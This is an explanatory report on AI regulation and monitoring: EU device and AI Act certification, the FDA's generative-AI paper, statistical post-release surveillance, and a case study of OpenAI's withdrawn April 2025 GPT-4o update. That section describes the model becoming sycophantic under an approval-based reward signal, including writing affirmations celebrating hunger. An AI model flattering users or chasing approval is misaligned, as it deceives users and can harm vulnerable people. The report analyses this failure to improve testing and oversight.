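A duty to investigate when there is evidence of a problem is weak if the notified body seldom looks for evidence. An inspector who announces every visit and never tests a product is unlikely to find any, so the warning has to come from others, as it did when surgeons reported ruptured implants.

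### Stricter rules for medical devices

The European Commission had already tried to correct this after the scandal by issuing a recommendation, which Lexaris reproduces. It set benchmarks for audits and unannounced visits because notified bodies interpreted the rules differently. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021, now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test a sample from production. For Class III devices they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material the maker bought or produced matches the number of finished devices, which is close to the check Schmitt had proposed.

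The regulation also requires more clinical evidence. A manufacturer can still rely on data from an equivalent device, but to avoid a clinical study of a new implant by relying on a competitor's device, it needs a contract giving it access to the competitor's technical file. A company that names a competitor's product as its 510(k) predicate doesn't need access to that file. Existing notified bodies also had to reapply for authorisation under stricter rules on competence and independence.

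Nobody has shown convincingly whether the regulation has made devices safer. Many products on sale still have certificates issued under the old rules, which makes it difficult to compare safety before and after the change. The EU's device database is also incomplete. Its module for incident reports was not among the four that became compulsory in May 2026. Even with good data, a rise in reports could mean that makers were following the stricter reporting rules.

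The effect on supply is clearer. Notified bodies could not recertify devices quickly enough, so in 2023 the EU moved the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to prevent shortages. Some makers stopped selling low-volume products instead of paying to recertify them. The delay kept other devices available, but it also let makers keep selling products that no notified body had assessed under the new rules.

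### Who assesses an AI system

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and biometrics, such as face recognition. AI is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside assessment. This covers most scan-reading software, because the medical device rules generally require a notified body to assess software that informs a diagnosis. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

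In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for products by a year:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as hiring software | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the maker fully applies harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses | 2 December 2027 |
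| Biometrics, if such standards are missing or the maker applies only part of them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Under the AI Act, a company that sells hiring software checks its own quality system and technical documents, declares that they meet the requirements, and registers the product in an EU database. No outsider has to review the documents before the software is sold, although national authorities can investigate later.

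For a medical device, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its usual assessment. These cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the amended Act, notified bodies already authorised for medical devices can check these requirements for now if authorities have verified their competence and independence, but they must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product's safety law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that makers need not meet the same requirement twice.

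In December 2025, the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of this arrangement and leaving AI requirements mostly to the device rules, but the July 2026 amendments made that change only for machinery.

### What a harmonised standard proves

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, it requires a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. European standards organisations are writing technical standards to supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each standard reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Makers may ignore the standard but must then prove compliance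 another way.

Only one such standard, EN 18286, was ready by October 2026. It covers the maker's quality system, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the two organisations responsible for the standard, says it "changes everything". EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to organise testing and record-keeping, but a company can follow it and still have no official standard for deciding whether its test scans resemble those in hospitals.

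The standards closest to that question are unfinished. A July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, listed drafts on risk management, datasets, bias, human oversight, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision systems. If the necessary standards are still missing in December 2027, makers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body, unless the Commission issues its own specifications. Makers of hiring software will assess their own products either way.

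CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and a later one, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives as August 2025 and a presentation published by the Council of the European Union gives as August 2026. According to the amending regulation, the high-risk rules were postponed because the standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on the draft went well. They would then deal with comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard could therefore take effect, and protect the companies that follow it, before a known weakness is corrected. Outsiders also have trouble following the drafting. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa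 Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Changed systems and older ones

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, the maker can avoid a new assessment for expected changes by describing them in advance. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan.

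The maker is still the first to judge whether a change is substantial, just as a US company decides whether a change needs a new 510(k). A maker might decide that adding a feature like TruSeg isn't a substantial change. But a notified body audits makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once a year and can challenge such a decision, while makers of hiring software face no equivalent audit.

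Systems already on sale when the rules begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. The exemption covers a whole product model, so a company that sells one unit before then can keep selling identical units without an AI Act assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Unlike the US exception for devices on sale before 1976, this one doesn't help later products, since each new model needs its own assessment. But it may discourage a company from making a major improvement to an old program, because the improved version would need to meet all the new requirements.

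### Monitoring and incident reports

Makers must also collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and use it to check that the system still complies. Their technical documentation must include a plan for this monitoring. Organisations that use the system must watch how it operates, tell the maker about risks and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

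The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Makers wanted flexibility, and monitoring a hiring program does take different data than monitoring a bleeding detector. But without a common format, authorities will find it harder to compare what two makers of bleeding detectors have measured.

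A plan can meet these requirements and still miss a loss of accuracy. To calculate sensitivity, the maker needs to know how many bleeds its program failed to flag, which logs of the program's output don't show. Someone at the hospital has to compare the output with the radiologists' findings and send the results to the maker. Statistical methods for detecting a decline need this comparison too. A plan that relies mainly on complaints will have the same gaps as the FDA's adverse event database.

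The Act separately requires makers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The maker must report once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and generally no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

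Medical devices already have their own reporting rules, so the AI Act adds only one type of report for them. If a program misses a bleed and the patient dies, the maker reports the death under the Medical Device Regulation. If the program works worse for one ethnic group in a way that breaks discrimination law, the maker reports that under the AI Act. A maker can use one plan for the monitoring required by both laws.

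The medical device rules also require makers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Reporting such trends suits AI better than reporting single failures, if the maker gets enough data from hospitals to detect a rise.

### How far process predicts performance

The strongest reason to assess a company's processes is that poor ones cause some of the worst faults. Hall classed more than 90% of the most serious US recalls as quality-system failures, using a broad definition of the term. A company that tests its whole product before each release is more likely to notice faults that accuracy tests miss, such as a program opening the wrong patient's scan.

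Process checks can also remain useful when the product changes. A trial like the Swedish breast-screening one provides evidence only about the version tested. If an auditor finds that the maker tests every update on new scans from several hospitals, a hospital has some assurance about later versions.

For hiring software, there may be no good alternative to auditing how the company developed it. Nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so there is no reference standard for measuring the program's accuracy across all applicants. An auditor can still check how the company chose its training data and whether it tested for bias.

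The AI Act could also make field performance easier to study. Makers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so hospitals will have a figure to compare with their own results. FDA summaries often don't include such a figure.

A sound process can still produce a misleading figure. Aidoc's neck-fracture program exceeded its premarket test goal, and an auditor checking whether the company had followed its plan might have found nothing wrong. Yet the program missed nearly half the fractures at the University of Wisconsin. The AI Act requires test data to represent the people and settings in which the system will operate, so a good auditor should ask how many old fractures and poor-quality scans the test included. How often auditors ask this will depend on their expertise and on standards that don't yet exist.

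Outside assessors also have a financial reason not to be too demanding, because makers choose and pay them. Stricter supervision of notified bodies can reduce this problem, but most Annex III systems won't have an outside assessor. Their makers will decide whether their own evidence is good enough, under a law that seldom sets a minimum accuracy.

A fraud like PIP's would be easier to catch in software. Unlike implants, which can each differ from the approved design, copies of a program are identical, so a hospital can use a checksum (a short code calculated from a file) to confirm that it has the certified version. A checksum does not help if the certified version itself performs poorly on the hospital's scans. That problem is closer to the case of the ASR hip, a certified design that failed.

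## A ChatGPT update withdrawn within days

OpenAI did not need approval from a regulator or notified body to update ChatGPT in April 2025. The company tested a new version of GPT-4o, the AI model then behind the chatbot, and made its own decision to release it. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

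The episode shows how a product can pass its developer's tests and still fail in ordinary use, and OpenAI described those tests in unusual detail. It is not evidence for or against 510(k) clearance or European certificates.

### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains each update. Staff first show the model examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

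The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66, if approval makes up 20% of the total, but the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, if approval makes up 40%.

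Each change had looked beneficial on its own, as had the features combined in the ASR XL hip. OpenAI did test the combined model, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

### The tests and the decision to release

OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users trying to cause harm and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the rest kept the old one, and compared users' ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

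Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also talked to it. Some felt it was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time.

OpenAI weighed these impressions against the update's good test results and released it because users had liked it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

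### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. By 30 April, several journalists working on the story had contacted Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI.

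By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could have reached a great many of them in even a few days. Still, OpenAI withdrew it much faster than the ASR hip was recalled. The worldwide recall came about three years after the Australian registry named one version of the hip an outlier. OpenAI could act faster because it ran the model on its own computers and could replace it for everyone at once. Users could also see the fault in ordinary replies, whereas a patient can't see that a program has missed a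 bleed.

### Why testing missed the fault

The sycophancy was probably common, since users noticed it within days. If 5% of replies had been clearly sycophantic, 100 test conversations with one reply each would have had a 99% chance of including at least one such reply (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). But none of OpenAI's release tests scored replies for sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

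The A/B test could not reliably show whether the model's replies had become more useful or merely more flattering, because it measured user approval, which the new reward signal had also trained the model to win. The new version was likely to score well in either case.

Some of the harm also takes many conversations to develop. One flattering reply may please a user and do little damage, but a chatbot that praises a poor business plan every day for a month might persuade someone to quit their job. A short A/B test would record the user's satisfaction but end before they quit. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Other replies, like the affirmations about hunger, were harmful on their own, and a simple test of single replies could have caught them.

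### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to testers' impressions, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

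Acting on testers' doubts would have stopped this update. But the value of such doubts depends on how often testers also have them about updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI did not publish that figure. If testers object to half of all updates, managers may learn to overrule them, much as radiologists seem to have learned to ignore marks on mammograms.

A test for sycophancy also detects only sycophancy. A developer can look for faults nobody has anticipated by replaying past conversations. With users' permission, staff remove the chatbot's last reply from each conversation, have the new version write another, and compare the two. Hospitals do much the same when they run software on stored scans before radiologists start using it.

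Replay provides a realistic mix of requests, but it works best for single replies, because each user's next message responded to the old version. It cannot show how people would change after weeks of using the new one.

### Why general-purpose models don't fit an intended use

A bleeding detector takes a head scan and either sends an alert or doesn't. Reviewers can compare its intended use with a predicate's and measure how many bleeds it finds. ChatGPT accepts almost any request and can answer the same question differently each time, and many requests have no single correct answer to test it against.

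Testers can't cover every conversation either. Even if users could send only ten kinds of message at each turn, ten turns would allow ten billion (10¹⁰) different conversations. Testing a sample helps, but if testers find no harmful conversations in a sample of 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, that rate would mean 500,000 harmful conversations a week.

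People may also use a product in ways its developer did not plan for. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus for the company. A clearance based on the developer's original intentions might not have covered that use.

Frequent updates add to the difficulty. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, the next version could be ready before the 90-day notice period required for a 510(k) ended.

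### EU duties for general-purpose models

The EU regulates developers of general-purpose models but does not require anyone to certify a model before release. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

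These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, about three months after the rollback, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer might now have to consider whether sycophancy poses a systemic risk, but the Act doesn't prescribe a test for it or set an acceptable level. If a company builds a high-risk product, such as hiring software, on a general-purpose model, the product needs a conformity assessment even though the model doesn't.

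### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA regulates medical products, some of which may contain a general-purpose model. MedTech Dive reports that most of the AI devices the agency has authorised do not use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how to regulate devices that use it. The agency describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposed change in policy, and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

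The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts software that estimates a patient's future heart risk with software that tells a patient to seek emergency care. A chatbot might move from general information to firm instructions within one conversation.

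The FDA is considering a pre-sale assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run standard tests of the device's clinical knowledge, analysis and safety, then confirm the results with clinical evidence. That evidence might come from past patients' data, a prospective study or "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a working clinic without affecting anyone's care. Shadow deployment would show how the device handles real cases. But because nobody acts on the output, shadow deployment could not show how doctors or patients would respond, which is where the early mammography software seems to have failed.

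*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) objects that the FDA has not discussed how makers should set the requirements they test a device against. OpenAI's experience supports this objection. Its published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not turned that principle into a release test with a passing score.

A device maker may depend on a model that another company controls. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the maker must evaluate the finished device, and the FDA asks how the maker would detect changes to the underlying model. If the model's developer released an update like OpenAI's to GPT-4o, a symptom checker built on the model might start giving false reassurance even though its maker had changed no code. The FDA suggests that model developers could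 voluntarily give it confidential information for device makers to cite in their submissions.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed such a trade but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice. The GPT-4o rollback shows that monitoring can work quickly when users can recognise a fault and the developer can reverse it, but neither condition is certain for a medical device.

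### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some of the disagreement predated those comments. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device makers' lobby group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

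In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the two measures of risk to decide how much evidence a maker needs, but not which regulatory route it must take. The Chamber asks the FDA for worked examples and for tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, instead of tests of general "competency". Specific tests have a clear advantage because a good overall score can hide a serious weakness, as it did in OpenAI's results.

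The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that the risk depends on the safeguards between the software's output and a medical decision. The FDA is concerned that patients may be less able than doctors to judge whether an output is reliable. OpenAI's A/B test partly supports that concern, since the users who tried the sycophantic version seemed to like it.

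Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that doctors' and hospitals' groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. Developers know what they changed in each update, but even if they were fully responsible for performance, they would need hospitals to share the patient records that show whether a device's advice was right.

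## How to monitor an AI system after release

Monitoring has to combine the maker's knowledge of each software version with hospitals' patient records. Its designers must decide what to record, who determines the correct answers, what to compare the results with, what should trigger action, and who may switch the system off.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts and found no well-resourced monitoring programme at hospitals, even at large academic centres that build AI themselves. One interviewee recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months before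 a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

### What each kind of surveillance can detect

Passive reporting, which the FDA's adverse event database relies on, is the cheapest method. At a 2010 workshop, the FDA official Susan Gardner said the agency received about 200,000 reports a year, according to the National Academies' *Food and Drug Administration Postmarket Surveillance Activities and Recall Studies*. Manufacturers sent 93% of the reports, and hospitals and similar facilities sent only 3%.

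A registry, like those for artificial joints, records every use of a product as well as every failure. A registry for scan-reading software would need to include each scan and the diagnosis doctors eventually made.

The FDA can also require a maker to study its product after release, either as a condition of premarket approval or, for certain Class II and III devices, through an order under Section 522 of the device law. Gardner said that Section 522 studies could generally last no more than three years and that agreeing on a plan took time, which made them a poor way to answer an urgent safety question.

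In continuous monitoring, a hospital or maker analyses results as they arrive.

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Passive reporting | A striking fault, such as an alert attached to the wrong patient | A gradual loss of accuracy, because nobody counts the correct results |
| Registry | A product or version that does worse than its rivals | Harm that leaves no recorded event |
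| Required follow-up study | The answer to a specific question, such as whether accuracy varies with age | Faults outside that question, and changes after the study ends |
| Continuous monitoring | A change at one hospital within weeks or months | Very rare faults, and small changes at hospitals with few cases |

### What to record

The hospital should log every eligible scan, including those the program never received or could not process. For each scan, it should record the program's result, the time of any alert, the scanner, the software version, the alert threshold and the radiologist's conclusion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests also tracking signals that require no extra reading of scans, such as how often clinicians override the program and how many IT complaints they file.

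Hospitals can pool their records only if they identify the product precisely. According to Gardner, the bar codes on most devices in 2010 gave the manufacturer and model but not the serial or batch number. The FDA has since introduced unique device identifiers, which for downloaded software include the version number. Without the version number, analysts could mix data from a good release with data from a bad one, as the British registry did with combinations of materials in a hip implant.

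The same version of a model can perform differently at two hospitals if they use different alert thresholds or send it images in different ways. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the model version for each release and recording the data and other software that went into it. Anyone who retrains the model, changes a threshold or alters how data reach it should reassess its accuracy.

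Hospitals also have to keep the records long enough. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform on stored chest X-rays at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in Britain. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data too late to analyse its images or the AI programs' results on them. A slow loss of accuracy could easily take longer than 30 days to find.

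### Who supplies the truth

The obvious reference standard for a bleeding detector is the radiologist's report. In their joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies recommend using the report as a substitute for ground truth and accept that a hospital can't calculate true sensitivity in real time.

A radiologist's report is a weaker standard for checking the program if the radiologist relied on the program and missed the same bleeds. To check for this, the hospital can have another radiologist re-read a random sample of scans without seeing the program's result or the first radiologist's report.

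A random sample will contain few of these shared misses. Even if one in every 1,000 scans that both called normal showed a bleed, a sample of 500 such scans would contain only half a missed bleed on average. Searching the records for patients who came back with a bleed within days takes less work, but mainly finds bleeds that got worse. A hospital could do both, using the search to find individual errors and the random sample to estimate how common they are.

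For other products, such as breast-screening software, it takes much longer to find out whether the output was correct. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that accuracy-based methods suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring, because these methods need confirmed diagnoses.

### What to compare with, and how many cases it takes

A hospital should compare its results with both the maker's stated accuracy and its own test before installation. The first comparison shows whether the program performs as advertised, and the second shows whether its performance has changed. If the Wisconsin hospital had compared the neck-fracture program only with its own early results, a steady sensitivity of 55% would not have raised an alarm.

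Suppose the bleeding detector should have a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital wants to know if it has fallen to 80%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of confirmed bleeds it needs is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If 1% of scans show a bleed, somebody has to check about 6,900 scans to find 69 bleeds. At 50 head scans a day, this takes about four and a half months.

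The program would normally miss about seven of the 69. If the hospital investigates whenever the program misses 12 or more, it will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect the fall about 75% of the time. The 75% is slightly below the planned 80% because the formula is approximate and misses come in whole numbers.

Smaller drops in sensitivity require far more data to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires about 253 bleeds, or nearly 17 months of scans at the same hospital. The calculation assumes that the original sensitivity is known to be 90%. If the hospital has to estimate it from its own scans, detecting a fall to 80% requires about 157 bleeds from before the suspected fall and another 157 from after it.

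Analysts should look at each hospital's results separately as well as pooling them. Pooling is quicker, but if a new scanner makes the program fail at one hospital out of ten, the average may barely change.

### Raising the alarm sooner

A hospital that tested each month's data separately at the 5% significance level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changed (1 − 0.95¹²). Waiting for 69 new bleeds before each test would produce fewer false alarms but could leave a serious fault in place for months.

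A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates a running score after every confirmed case. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the hospital could add six points for each bleed the program misses and subtract one for each bleed it flags, keeping the score at or above zero. A miss gets about six times the weight because it is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, while a correct alert is only slightly less likely (ln 2 / ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 5.9).

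Away from zero, the score falls by an average of 0.3 points per bleed while sensitivity is 90%, so it keeps returning to zero. If sensitivity drops to 80%, the score rises by an average of 0.4 points per bleed. The hospital investigates when it reaches a chosen limit:

| Limit | Average time to a false alarm at 90% sensitivity | Average time to detect a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 184 bleeds (1 year) | 32 bleeds (9 weeks) |
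| 24 points | 429 bleeds (2.3 years) | 46 bleeds (13 weeks) |
| 30 points | 923 bleeds (5 years) | 61 bleeds (17 weeks) |

The times are for 50 scans a day, 1% of them with a bleed, and a score that starts at zero. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer wait to detect a real problem. A hospital that can investigate an alarm in an afternoon might choose 18 points, while one that would have to bring in the maker's engineers might prefer 30. Large failures show up much sooner. If sensitivity fell to 55%, the score would reach 24 points after about a dozen bleeds, which would take less than four weeks.

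### Watching inputs and outputs

Because confirmed diagnoses are slow and expensive to obtain, many monitoring systems also track the program's inputs and outputs. Inputs include patients' ages, scanner settings and image features. Outputs include how often the program sends an alert. Software can compare both with earlier data without confirmed diagnoses.

A change in inputs does not always reduce accuracy. If a hospital starts treating more people over 80 and the detector works equally well at every age, its sensitivity stays the same. Measured sensitivity can also fall when the scans look the same, for example if radiologists start reporting tiny bleeds they used to ignore.

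Tracking a detector's alert rate is a reasonable way to detect extra false alarms but a very poor way to detect extra misses. If 1% of scans show a bleed, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity sends alerts on 10.8% of scans. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the alert rate drops only to 10.7%, which nobody would notice. If specificity instead falls from 90% to 88%, the alert rate rises to 12.8%.

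*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in Ontario before and after COVID-19 arrived. Monitoring software reduced each image to a short list of numbers, combined these with an AI program's predictions for 14 conditions, and tested whether recent X-rays differed from older ones. The software detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, but the AI program's average AUROC (the chance that it scores a patient with a condition higher than one without it) hardly changed.

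This stability is only partly reassuring, because an average over 14 conditions can hide a drop in performance on one of them. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients in further tests, results for single conditions were more sensitive to the change than the averages were.

The method also needed many images. With samples of 500, it never reliably detected an increase in the share of men, and with 4,000 it did so only when the increase reached 40%. A hospital taking 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

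Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a program that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They detected no shift at two hospitals that had switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, although the switch might have been expected to disturb the program. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests caused detectable shifts, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

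Subasri and colleagues also report that retraining the program when they detected a shift raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. This is hard to believe because it would mean the unchanged program scored at most 0.56 (AUROC can't exceed 1), barely better than guessing. In the diagnostic groups for which they give results, the original program scored between 0.75 and 0.87.

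Luis and colleagues monitored two commercial chest X-ray programs. At the trust with usable data, their platform marked 78 of 898 images as unusual, and about 90% of these had a real problem such as poor positioning. The researchers had used the same images to set a threshold that would mark just under a tenth of them, so the share marked means little. CUSUM charts of the programs' outputs raised alarms for four findings, although neither maker had updated its software. The researchers ran many charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so some of these alarms may be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

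The platform also tracked how often readers accepted the programs' results. At one trust, agreement rose from roughly 70% to 83% over ten sessions, according to the researchers' model. Without confirmed diagnoses, the researchers could not tell whether readers had begun to trust the programs too much or had learned when the programs were right.

An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to measure the program's accuracy again, as the radiology societies recommend, before deciding whether to retrain it. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes research in which a change in images was mistaken for a change in how common a disease was. Adjusting the program's probabilities for that supposed change made them less reliable.

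### When a warning prevents what it predicts

Predictions of future events are harder to monitor than detections of something already present, because doctors may act on a prediction and prevent the event, whereas an alert about a bleed does not change whether there was blood on the scan.

Suppose a program warns that 100 patients are at high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and 40 of them would develop it without extra treatment. The program's positive predictive value (PPV) is 40%. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent half the cases, only 20 of them develop sepsis, and the measured PPV drops to 20%. If another 20 patients develop sepsis without a warning, measured sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the program flagged, also drops, from 67% (40 of 60) to 50% (20 of 40). A monitoring team that sees these drops might switch off the program, even though its warnings helped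 doctors prevent 20 cases.

The opposite error, in which a harmful program appears to work well, is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a program predicts will live longest. The program predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die soonest, but these tumours respond best to radiotherapy. Once the hospital stops treating these patients, they die even sooner, and the program looks more accurate than before.

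Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a simple model with one yes-or-no patient feature and one treatment. In the same model, they also prove that if predicted risks match observed outcomes both before and after doctors start using the program, the program has not usefully changed their decisions. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a program that guides treatment is helping.

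One possible correction is to monitor only the patients who received standard care. These patients tend to have low predicted risk, so a simple count would still be biased. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that monitoring can still work if analysts compare patients with similar predicted risks over time. The method requires that doctors' reasons for treating some patients and not others either be in the data or bias the results by a constant amount. The researchers, some of whom worked at the FDA, tested it on a program that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the program unchanged, but a continually retrained version remained accurate.

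Another correction is to give more weight to high-risk patients who go untreated. If only a quarter of high-risk patients go untreated, analysts can count each untreated patient four times to represent the treated ones as well. This works only if the two groups are otherwise similar. It fails if doctors treat every high-risk patient, which becomes more likely as the program gets better.

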